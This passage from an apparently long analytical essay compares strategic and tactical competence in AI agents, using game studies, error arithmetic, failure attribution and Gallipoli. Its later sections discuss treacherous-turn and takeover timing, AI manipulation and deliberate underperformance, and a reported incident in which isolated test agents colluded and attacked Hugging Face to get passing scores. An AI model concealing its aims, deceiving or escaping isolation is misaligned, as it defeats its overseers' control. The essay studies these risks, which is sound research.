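Claude Fable 5 also wrote an engine. It scored 37.5% in its first unreviewed games and averaged 73.3% over the last five rounds, counting a draw as half a win. Stockfish was playing well below full strength, so these scores don't imply expert chess, but they show that the language model doesn't have to find the tactics itself. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol is a good tactician then depends on whether its program counts as part of the agent, because the model left pieces open to capture for nothing when it played alone, but the program looks for checkmates automatically.

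Other researchers build this division into the system. *Vox Deorum* (Chen et al., 2025) describes an agent for the strategy game Civilization V, in which players develop an empire over hundreds of turns. A language model sets the overall direction, such as which kind of victory to pursue, and the game's conventional AI moves the individual units. The researchers ran 2,327 complete games with two open models and compared these models with a strong conventional AI that made all its own decisions. The language models were competitive and played in noticeably different styles.

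This design is useful for measuring strategy because the same code handles tactics on both sides, so a difference in results should come mainly from the strategic choices. The rough parity suggests that these models could make high-level choices about as well as the conventional program, without having to move units well. It doesn't show that they would have moved the units badly. Testing that would also require giving the language model control of the units and leaving the strategy to the conventional AI.

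### Nuclear crises

The games so far end with a clear winner and no later consequences, but a country that gets its way in an international crisis can be left with more enemies or fewer options. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

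At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model conceded or withdrew, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

The models did reason about later consequences within the crisis. They discussed their own credibility and how an opponent would interpret a signal. Claude tended to keep its word while the stakes were low and to go further than it had announced once they were high. This resembles an agent that builds trust and then exploits it. GPT-5.2 was restrained and did badly in open-ended games, but when there was a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of its games.

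GPT-5.2's behaviour would make sense in the known last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting has no later consequences. But a nuclear exchange has consequences after the deadline, and a model that ignores them has let the game's deadline limit how far ahead it plans. The simulations can't show whether that is a flaw in the models or in the set-up, because the games stopped when the crisis did and the scoring rewarded whoever had prevailed by then. A model that understood this and played to win was responding sensibly to the task. One could test strategic competence by continuing the simulation for several years after the crisis, telling the models about this in advance, and seeing whether they choose differently.

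### Scores that rise together

There is also strong evidence that models' abilities are related. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the variation. Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, to explain the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Both samples consist of older models, and neither study tested strategy and tactics in a conflict. Scores for the two skills would probably still rise together, since larger models with more training usually improve at many things at once.

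But a correlation across models measures whether they keep the same order and relative spacing on both tests, not whether any one model is equally good at both skills. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on tactics than on strategy, the correlation would be perfect even though every model had a large gap.

It also leaves room for exceptions. If one puts both scores on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at r, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of

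√(2(1 − r))

If scores on the two skills have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between a model's standardized scores has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, about one model in 40 will be at least one standard deviation better at one skill than the other, relative to other models. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about one in nine.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across the nine language models in Bai and colleagues' study, scores on the easy problems with and without options correlate at about 0.94. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far ahead on both, the correlation falls to about 0.63. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.6V do equally well with four options, but Flash solves nearly ten times as many problems as GLM-4.6V without them. Both versions test tactics on the same positions, so even within a narrow skill, models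 can match on one part and differ on another.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of general models includes a starker example, in which three models ranked in exactly the opposite order on mathematics and Go. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.6% on a mathematics benchmark and 17.6% on the Go positions, o1-mini scored 95.0% and 27.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.8% and 34.3%. With three models, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six, so it doesn't refute a general factor. But it shows that among models of similar overall strength, a high score in one field can be a poor guide to performance in another.

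For the same reason, a general factor can't rule out a strong strategist with a serious tactical weakness, just as KataGo's high rating didn't rule out its trouble with circular groups. None of these studies gave the same models matched tests of both skills, so they can't establish a double dissociation either. The best evidence so far is of agents whose stated knowledge, chosen moves and overall results don't match, and several of those failures began because the board was missing or a check wasn't run.

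## How is the harm of a tactical error measured and traced to its source?

The damage from a tactical weakness depends on how often a plan exposes the agent to it. Suppose a plan passes through n critical decisions, and the agent has a probability ε of making a fatal error at each. If the errors are independent, the plan survives with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| Chance of a fatal error per decision | Critical decisions | Chance that the plan survives |
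|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 60.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 90.4% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 95.1% |

An agent with a 1% error rate gains almost as much from using strategic skill to find a plan with a fifth as many critical decisions as from using tactical skill to cut its error rate to 0.1%. Such a plan may not be available, because in a game with a high critical rate, most wrong moves turn a won position into a draw or a loss.

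Some errors are recoverable. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, its fatal error rate falls from ε to ε(1 − r). Repairing half of them raises the first figure in the table from 60.5% to 77.8%. Repairing nine in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors.

### When errors are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption. An agent might make no fatal errors in nine campaigns out of ten, then make them at 10% of the critical decisions in the tenth because it misjudges a pattern its opponent uses. Its average error rate is still 1%, but a plan with 50 critical decisions now survives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰, or 90.1% of the time. With 10 decisions, the figure is 93.5%.

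For this agent, the shorter plan adds only 3 percentage points, compared with 30 when errors are independent. The remaining danger comes from one kind of situation, so the agent would gain more from avoiding that situation or learning to handle it than from making fewer decisions. The agent may not know it has a problem, because the problem doesn't show up in nine campaigns out of ten.

AI agents' errors seem to be far from independent. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how their success rates fall on tasks that take a skilled person longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute of the time a skilled person would need. He withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible model fitted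 the data best with a risk that declined during the task for every agent.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve can't show whether risk declines during a task. The risk could be constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. The average success rate would then fall more slowly at long lengths, because the successes there would come mostly from the safer tasks.

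Repeated attempts at a task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk stays constant during each task and the mix of safer and riskier tasks is the same at every length, two attempts at a one-hour task involve as much total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. In METR's older data, Zhao found that both attempts succeeded more often than this for all five frontier models. This is evidence against a constant or declining risk, but it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The risk may rise during a task, or human time may be a poor measure of difficulty.

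Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent's average success rate can therefore be a poor guide to its chances on a particular task, even one of typical length.

### Was an agent that blunders ever a strong strategist?

One can use the arithmetic of repeated risk to argue that a strong strategist would never lose to its own tactical error:

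1. Strategic competence includes judging which futures one can reach, and this depends on how well one will carry out a plan.
2. A strong strategist therefore allows for its own error rate when it chooses a plan.
3. An agent that loses everything to one tactical error chose a plan that could not survive such an error.
4. So the agent was not a strong strategist.

The first two steps are right when the agent knows the risk and can avoid it. Suppose an ambitious plan has 50 critical decisions and wins a prize worth 1, while a modest plan has 10 and wins 0.8, and any error loses the prize. At a 1% error rate, the ambitious plan is worth 0.605 on average and the modest one 0.724. At 0.1%, they are worth 0.951 and 0.792. An agent that knows it errs 1% of the time and still picks the ambitious plan has made a strategic mistake, even if it happens to win. Go programs sensibly make the opposite choice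 when they are ahead and give up points for safety.

In 1975 the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a related test for equilibria. In his test, each player's hand may "tremble", so that every available move has some small chance of being made by mistake. An equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if the players' plans approach it as these chances shrink to zero. This rules out plans that are good only if nobody ever makes a mistake, but the test is too weak to support the objection. As ε approaches zero, the ambitious plan's value approaches 1 and the modest plan's approaches 0.8, so a plan can pass Selten's test and still be a bad choice for an agent with a 1% error rate.

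Theorists also disagree about whether rational players should plan for their own mistakes. In Eric van Damme's alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for other people's future errors but not their own. Jean-François Mertens illustrated the difference with a game in which two players vote secretly on which of them will do an effortless task. Each gets 1 if the task is done correctly and 0 otherwise. If each votes for the other, an outsider does it with no risk of error. Under van Damme's equilibrium, both players vote for themselves and do the task correctly if chosen. Under Selten's equilibrium for games with several stages, at least one player believes they are at least as likely as the other to make a mistake, and so votes for the other.

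Mertens's case is a good argument against excessive self-doubt when the task really is effortless. But real agents often have error rates too high to ignore, and an agent that errs more than its partner should hand over the task.

The last step of the objection is wrong, because the best available plan may still fail. At a 1% error rate, the modest plan fails 9.6% of the time. An agent that correctly chose that plan and then blundered has made a catastrophic tactical error without making a strategic one. Sometimes there is no safer plan. Petrosian lost his queen because he overlooked a direct attack on it, and nearly any plan in chess requires a player to notice such attacks.

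Blind spots are a problem for the second step. KataGo kept rating its position as winning while the adversary surrounded its circular group, and nothing in its experience contradicted that rating. Several theories of mistakes, such as Roger Myerson's "proper equilibrium", assume that players make more harmful errors less often. This is reasonable for slips, where the player knows each move's value. But an agent that rates a losing move as best will choose it every time, however harmful it is.

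An agent could still keep something in reserve in case it has weaknesses it doesn't know about. This would help it survive some of them, but it still wouldn't know which fights to avoid. KataGo, for example, might have tried to play safely by relying on the group it wrongly rated as secure.

An opponent can also force critical decisions on an agent, or steer it towards the ones it finds hardest. If this raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, a plan with 10 critical decisions survives 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than a plan with 50 critical decisions at the 1% rate.

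A fair test of strategic competence compares the agent's choice with the best plan available to it, given its measured error rate and what it could have known. A defender of the objection could reply that a strong strategist would foresee its blind spots and its opponent's tricks. That would make a strong strategist, by definition, an agent that never loses to a tactical error, so no evidence could count against the claim that strong strategists avoid such losses.

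### Dividing a loss among decisions

Suppose an agent wins less often than it should, and a tester wants to know which of its decisions are responsible. The performance difference lemma is a standard result from reinforcement learning that divides the total loss among single decisions. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with one of the first statements of it. For a game with a fixed number of decisions and no discounting, one can write it as

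V(start) − W = E[sum over decisions t of (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here V(s) is the chance of winning from position s if a reference player, such as a perfect program, takes over. Q(s, a) is the chance of winning if the agent makes move a before the reference player takes over. W is the agent's own chance of winning from the start, and E is an average over the games the agent actually plays. The term for each decision is the winning chance the agent gives up by making that move.

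The proof is that, on average, Q after one move equals V at the next position, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation for the case where later rewards count for less.

In an invented example, a commander makes three decisions, after which the result depends only on chance. With perfect decisions, the probability of winning would be 0.80.

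| Decision | What the commander does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Always takes a route worth 0.70 instead of 0.80 | 0.100 |
| Timing | Half the time attacks too late, reducing 0.70 to 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Reply to a counterattack | Loses the battle outright 10% of the time from 0.70, and 20% of the time from 0.50 | 0.085 |

The commander wins with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.515. The total loss is 0.80 − 0.515 = 0.285, which equals the sum of the three losses.

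The method assigns an error to the moment it happens, even if its effects appear much later. This removes the delay that Gray considered the main difficulty in judging strategy, but only if somebody knows the true values. An analyst who used KataGo's own estimates to explain its losses to the adversary would often blame moves it made when the game was already lost.

The lemma also doesn't classify a decision as tactical or strategic, and how it divides the loss among decisions depends on the reference player. Suppose the route worth 0.80 leads to complicated fighting that this commander would win only 40% of the time. The commander wins 51.5% of the time on the simpler route, so taking it was the right choice, even though it appears in the table as a loss of 0.10.

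One can also apply the lemma in the other direction, by following the games the perfect player would play and valuing each position by the commander's own chances from there. Choosing the simpler route now counts as a gain of 0.515 − 0.40 = 0.115, while the later decisions account for a loss of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The net loss is still 0.285. Comparing an agent with perfect play shows how far it falls short, but a tester needs the second calculation to judge whether the agent planned well for its own abilities.

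### Replacing one part at a time

If an agent has separate tactical and strategic parts, a tester can replace each with a stronger one and see how the results change. The Civilization V agent described earlier could be tested this way, since a language model sets its strategy and ordinary code moves its units. The tester should measure all four combinations of original and stronger parts, because the effect of replacing one part may depend on the other.

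The ambitious and modest plans show how much this can matter. Suppose the original agent has a 1% error rate and a strategist that always chooses the ambitious plan. The replacements are a tactician with a 0.1% error rate and a cautious strategist that always chooses the modest plan:

| | Ambitious strategist | Cautious strategist |
|---|---|---|
| Original tactician | 0.605 | 0.724 |
| Stronger tactician | 0.951 | 0.792 |

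Replacing only the strategist adds about 0.12, which suggests that strategy was part of the problem. Replacing only the tactician adds 0.35, but replacing both adds just 0.19, because the new strategist's cautious plan wastes the stronger tactician's skill. If the tester replaces the tactician first, replacing the strategist then subtracts 0.16. Which strategist is better depends on the tactician, so there is no single answer to how much of the original agent's poor result came from its strategy.

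The Shapley value is a compromise that averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that it originated in 1953 as the unique fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, though it is unique only among rules that meet certain conditions, such as giving equal credit to parts that always contribute equally. In this example, the tactician gets (0.35 + 0.07)/2 = 0.21 and the strategist gets (0.12 − 0.16)/2 = −0.02. These add up to the correct total, but −0.02 would mislead someone who could replace only the strategist, since doing so would gain 0.12.

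*Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to language-model agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. If each module has a weak and a strong version, a complete test needs 2⁴, or 16, combinations. Publishing the results for every combination, and not only the averaged Shapley values, would let readers see which modules depend on each other.

Many language-model agents have no separate modules for planning and acting, since one model does both. A tester can still give the model a plan, as Sinha and colleagues did, or have the model write a plan for a stronger program to execute. But a plan that suits a weak tactician may look poor when a strong one executes it.

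### Random slips and repeated errors

A tester can also ask whether an agent's errors are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 6 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is correct, so the error comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

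The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per item. Variance made up a larger share of the error on items where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each item by length, variance also made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

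Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance's share of the error stayed the same or rose, and this trend was noisy. In small models trained to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. This suggests that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

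Combining several attempts makes random slips rarer, but it doesn't help if the same blind spot affects every attempt, just as Kramnik's rechecking didn't reveal the mate. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't reset the situation after a bad move. It could still compare several plans before acting.

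Strategic and tactical errors can each be consistent (bias) or vary between attempts (variance). KataGo's trouble with circular groups is a consistent tactical error, while an agent that adopts a different bad plan each time makes variable strategic errors. A consistent weakness can also look random in the final results. If an agent always mishandles one type of position but reaches it in only half its games, its results will vary even though the error is consistent. To separate these cases, researchers must restart the agent many times from the same critical position.

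Critics have challenged the terminology and the experiments. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent, and one that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers still defended the measure's link with task length as extremely robust.

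*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* accepts that link but explains it differently. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to only a few of the possible answers, while a longer one can justify more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

### Finding the decisive step

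Developers usually have a failed agent's log and want to know where the agent went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. For each failure, the dataset labels the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct too, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the dataset labels the earliest.

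Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each error. They were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion. The best automatic method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2%.

Later results are much better. The dataset has one set of short logs, with an average of 9 steps, and one of long logs, with an average of 29. *FALAT* (2026) introduced a search method that follows the dependencies between steps, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models:

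| Method | Decisive step found, short logs | Decisive step found, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted (FALAT's comparison) | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 7B, best prompt | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B, probe of its internal activity | 47.6% | 28.6% |

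Rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on long logs is a single log. Exact accuracy also understates how useful these methods are. *FALAT* reports that its wrong answers are usually close to the labelled step, so a developer can check a few neighbouring steps by hand.

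The last two rows suggest that models have information about the decisive step that doesn't reach their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify that step from the model's internal activity. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that seemed to locate the error and those that write the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short logs to 30.2%. Leela's network similarly discards chess solutions it has found. However, only the probe was trained on labelled failures, so part of its advantage over the prompted model may come from learning which kinds of step the annotators tended to blame.

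We can't yet tell from these datasets whether agents fail more often through strategy or tactics. One reason is that the rule of choosing the earliest mistake favours early steps, which is where planning usually happens. Suppose the commander in the earlier example takes the inferior route, attacks on time and then loses to the counterattack. The harm from the route is 0.10, and the harm from the reply to the counterattack is 0.70. If the commander would have won this time by taking the better route and playing perfectly from there, the route is the decisive mistake under Zhang and colleagues' definition, taken literally.

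*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) instead predicts the step with the lowest estimated reward, which is closer to the largest single loss in the lemma. In the commander's case, it would ideally select the reply to the counterattack. Both targets are reasonable, but they can be different steps, because an error that loses a little can come before one that loses almost everything.

A tester can also check a suspected step by experiment. *DoVer* (2025) edits the step and lets the system continue from there. This tests whether the correction helps that system, rather than a perfect one. *DoVer* also finds that many failures have more than one workable fix. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly describes labels for single steps as costly and often ambiguous. If a label listed every fix and the chance of success after each, no one would have to choose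 a single step to blame.

### Gallipoli

Historians face the same problem but cannot rerun the war. In early 1915 Britain and France tried to force their way through the Dardanelles, a narrow strait in Turkey, to threaten Constantinople, knock the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War and open a supply route to Russia. A naval attack failed on 18 March after several ships hit mines. The Allies landed troops on the Gallipoli peninsula on 25 April, but they never got far inland and left in January 1916.

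SBS's *Gallipoli doomed to fail but still matters* reports three historians' views. Chris Roberts blames two decisions by a brigade commander on the first day of the landing at Anzac, the Australian and New Zealand sector. The commander told his men to stop and dig in short of their objective, and diverted another brigade that should have gone to the heights. He feared an immediate counterattack, but none came for six hours. Peter Stanley thinks the landing could have succeeded if the Allies had concentrated all their troops there. Robin Prior disagrees and estimates that fighting well instead of badly would have gained perhaps "a few acres of ground".

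These are imagined substitution tests. Roberts replaces the commander's decisions, Stanley replaces the plan for the landing, and Prior replaces the quality of the fighting. Prior and Stanley disagree about whether the landing could have worked, but Roberts could be right about the landing even if the larger campaign was hopeless. For the campaign to succeed, the troops had to take the high ground, the guns and mines had to be cleared, the fleet had to reach Constantinople, and the Ottoman government had to give up. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the campaign's chance of success would have been about 6%. Guaranteeing that the troops took the high ground would have raised this only to 12.5%.

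Christopher Bell, in *Was Churchill's Dardanelles offensive doomed to fail?*, divides the blame differently. He thinks the naval attack had almost no chance of succeeding, but that this wasn't clear beforehand and the attack was worth trying as long as the Allies could easily break it off. Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, had promised that they could. On Bell's account, the plan allowed for failure, and the disastrous mistake was the later decision to send in an army instead of stopping. Judging the plan only by the final casualties would therefore blame it for a choice that the planners could still have avoided.

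Adams (2015), in *The Gallipoli Campaign*, blames both the strategy and its execution. British leaders assumed that the Ottoman army would fight poorly and that naval guns could destroy defences on land. They also used fishing trawlers with civilian crews to clear mines under fire. Whether the minesweeping failure was tactical or strategic depends on whether one blames the crews' performance or the decision to rely on them. According to *Gallipoli 100 years on* (2015), an article on the British government's history blog, the supply route to Russia was a goal worth a significant risk, but the government lacked both the capacity for the campaign and a proper assessment of its risks and benefits.

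Even some of the facts are disputed. Adams writes that the fleet had neutralised most of the mines at the mouth of the strait by midday on 18 March, while Bell writes that it didn't sweep a single mine that day. If Adams is right, the naval attack came closer to working and its execution deserves more of the blame. If Bell is right, the fleet had no effective way to clear the minefields, and better seamanship that day would have made little difference.

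## Would a hostile AI with uneven skills expose itself early?

The failed naval attack on the Dardanelles gave the Ottoman army five weeks' warning before the landings. A hostile AI might also fail at its first attempt and give people time to prepare. Whether that happens depends partly on the order in which its skills develop.

### The turn and the stumble

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a hostile AI might not expose itself through an early failed attempt. It might instead take what he called a "treacherous turn", cooperating while it is weak and pursuing its own aims once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on LessWrong, gives two reasons why a hostile AI might do this. While it is weak, it gains more by trading with people than by fighting them, and its developers have less reason to shut it down or change its goals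 if it seems friendly. Both reasons disappear once it is strong enough. The same logic applies to an agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent until the last round and then defects.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI), replied in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies soon get complicated. His paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it interactively as its intelligence approaches the human level.

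Others turned this reply into a prediction called the "sordid stumble". A forum post that Stuart Armstrong co-wrote defines it as the prediction that an AI without desirable values will reveal this before it can deceive people about it. This differs from Goertzel's claim because, if faking values is hard, few AIs may end up faking them, but those few could still be good at it.

To carry out a successful treacherous turn, an AI needs the strategic competence to judge that attacking now would ruin a better chance later, and the tactical competence to get through each test and conversation without revealing its intentions. A good strategist that lies badly would be caught while waiting, and a good liar with poor strategic judgement could fool every examiner but then attack too soon. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI therefore learns restraint and concealment before it has the power to win, whereas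 in the sordid stumble it starts to act on its hostility before it can reliably conceal it.

A small chance of a slip in each conversation adds up over thousands of them, as in the earlier calculation of repeated risk, which makes early exposure more likely. But if cooperation serves the AI's aims for now, it has little to fake and needs to lie only when someone asks what it would do with more power.

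### What a clean record is worth

In an essay for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that people know too little about God's reasons to infer that an apparently pointless evil is in fact pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligent AI would be so far beyond people that they could not infer good aims from its good behaviour. Danaher thinks both arguments greatly limit what anyone can claim to know.

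One can put numbers on that cost. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile. Let s be the chance that a hostile AI would have exposed itself by now, and assume that a friendly one never causes a false alarm. After a clean record, the chance that the AI is hostile is

0.2(1 − s) / (0.2(1 − s) + 0.8)

If an AI starts with a 20% chance of being hostile, and s is the chance that a hostile AI would have exposed itself by now, good behaviour so far lowers the 20% to about 2% when s is 0.9 and to 11% when s is 0.5. When s is zero, it stays at 20%. People who expect a hostile AI to expose itself early think s is high, while Bostrom's argument implies that s is close to zero for an AI capable enough to plan a treacherous turn. Good behaviour can't settle the dispute, because its value as evidence depends on who is right.

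### Misleading people without ever learning to lie

Armstrong argues in a post that an AI could mislead people from the start and get better at it over time. In the example, a company trains an AI to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". Readers are biased, so the AI learns to choose stories that seem unbiased to them. It might then discover that one obviously slanted story makes the twenty around it look fair, at least to some readers. If its reward depends on labels over a month, it also gains from stories that change readers' beliefs in ways that make them more likely to label stories "unbiased". It can extend these methods from the most suggestible readers to everyone else without ever making a clumsy first attempt to lie.

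An AI could learn to hide its abilities in the same way. In another of the post's examples, readers are angry to discover that a machine wrote their news, and they give better ratings to stories that sound artificial, so the AI learns to write worse.

This is a thought experiment, but it undermines the assumption that deception has to begin as a difficult new skill. It also assumes that nobody is checking the AI for manipulation. One reader replied that developers could put the AI in a simulated world with toy humans, where they could detect any manipulation. The AI would then either manipulate the toy humans and get caught, or hold back to win the developers' trust, which is the behaviour Bostrom described. The newsfeed AI would probably get caught, since it has no plan that requires it to hold back.

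### A good engineer and a bad strategist

Lee (2024) argues in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that an AI's skills may be uneven because developers can train it only on results they can evaluate, and evaluating a long-term decision may take years. Nanda makes a similar point about feedback on research and strategy. Lee also argues from evolution that humans may be relatively good at strategy but as inefficient at engineering as they are at mental arithmetic. Natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement, but it did little for engineering, because one person could invent a spear and everyone else could copy it.

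In a comment, Seth Herd objected that people learn strategy mostly from stories of other people's successes and failures, which an AI can read too. Lee answered that people tend to pass on stories that are surprising or fit their beliefs, so even decades of study make a person only somewhat wiser. Herd agreed with part of the conclusion, saying that an AI might have "some nasty blind spots" because it has no evolved sense of danger.

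The evolutionary argument is weaker than the argument about feedback. Natural selection favoured judgement about life in small groups, but hiding from a company's monitoring systems is new to everyone. The feedback argument has a weakness too, since developers can speed up feedback by training an AI in simulations where strategic decisions have quick results.

If Lee is right, methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI have a better chance of working. But he doesn't conclude that a bad strategist is safe, because it might make up for poor intuition by thinking longer about each decision, or build a second AI that is better at strategy. He also suggests that an AI able to engineer self-replicating machines might need no more strategic skill than a chatbot.

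### Faults, and when to wait

A related argument is that the first AGIs will be full of faults. Developers find faults mainly in the areas where they train and test a system, and nobody has training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. An AI needs much more ability to succeed at a takeover than to escape and attempt one. If many AIs become able to attempt a takeover before any can succeed, people will see failed attacks first.

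Critics reply that the gap might not last long, since Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. They also point out that an AI can choose a plan that doesn't require the skills it lacks. Defenders of the argument answer that any takeover involves many unrehearsed steps and unpredictable people, so the AI can't avoid every step it might get wrong.

The critics are right about weaknesses the AI knows it has, but it can't plan around a blind spot like KataGo's.

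A hostile AI might also attack early without misjudging anything. Suppose it cares only about success, and its chance of success is 5% now but would be 80% if it lasted until it was stronger. Waiting is better if its chance of lasting that long is above 0.05/0.80, or about 6%. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within weeks might reasonably estimate a lower chance and attack at once, even though it would fail 19 times in 20. As in the earlier model where a rival chooses first, waiting is worth little if the opportunity will soon be gone.

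### Acting in the world

Ben Weinstein-Raun argues in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that an AI crosses the dangerous threshold when it is better than the best groups of humans at "real-world strategic action", which includes predicting people, persuading them, building coalitions, acquiring resources and adjusting plans over years. This is broader than strategic competence as used here, because it also covers execution and the means to act. A brilliant planner inside a sealed simulation has no strategic power by his definition. However, an AI can hire people for tasks it does badly.

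One critic thought an AI with good strategic reasoning would have only a small advantage at first, because people would have their own AI tools. Weinstein-Raun replied that he meant strategic action rather than strategic reasoning, and that he accepts a threshold that rises as people become more capable. He and Lee seem to disagree about how dangerous a bad strategist with superb engineering skills would be. Weinstein-Raun expects no existential risk from AI before agents reach human level at strategic action, while Lee thinks superb engineering might be enough without it.

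These views lead to different expectations:

| View | Order in which abilities arrive | What people would see first |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | Restraint and concealment, then the power to win | Good behaviour until an attack succeeds |
| Sordid stumble | Hostile behaviour, then reliable concealment | Clumsy lies from a weak AI |
| Good engineer, bad strategist | Engineering, then strategy | Technical feats in the service of poor plans |
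| Many faults | The ability to attack, then the ability to win | Several failed attacks |
| Strategic action | No fixed order | No takeover until the AI has or can hire every skill it needs |

### Would one failure be enough?

Herd thought it "moderately unlikely" that a botched takeover would alert people enough to prevent a second. Much depends on how developers respond. Armstrong warns in a footnote that adjusting an AI until the alarm stopped sounding would be disastrous.

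For example, suppose that of 100 AIs, 50 are friendly, 40 are hostile and clumsy enough to expose themselves, and 10 are hostile and good at hiding it. If developers discard the 40 clumsy ones, 10 of the remaining 60 are hostile, or 17%. If they instead retrain the 40 until they stop showing hostility, and half acquire good values while the other half learn to hide, then 30 of the 100 are hostile, all of them hidden. Four-fifths of the hostile AIs made the sordid stumble in both cases, but in the second, retraining taught some of them to conceal their aims. KataGo's developers faced a milder version of this problem, since training KataGo against one attack left it open to the next.

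### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved by the permitted route and were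 looking for another way to get a passing score.

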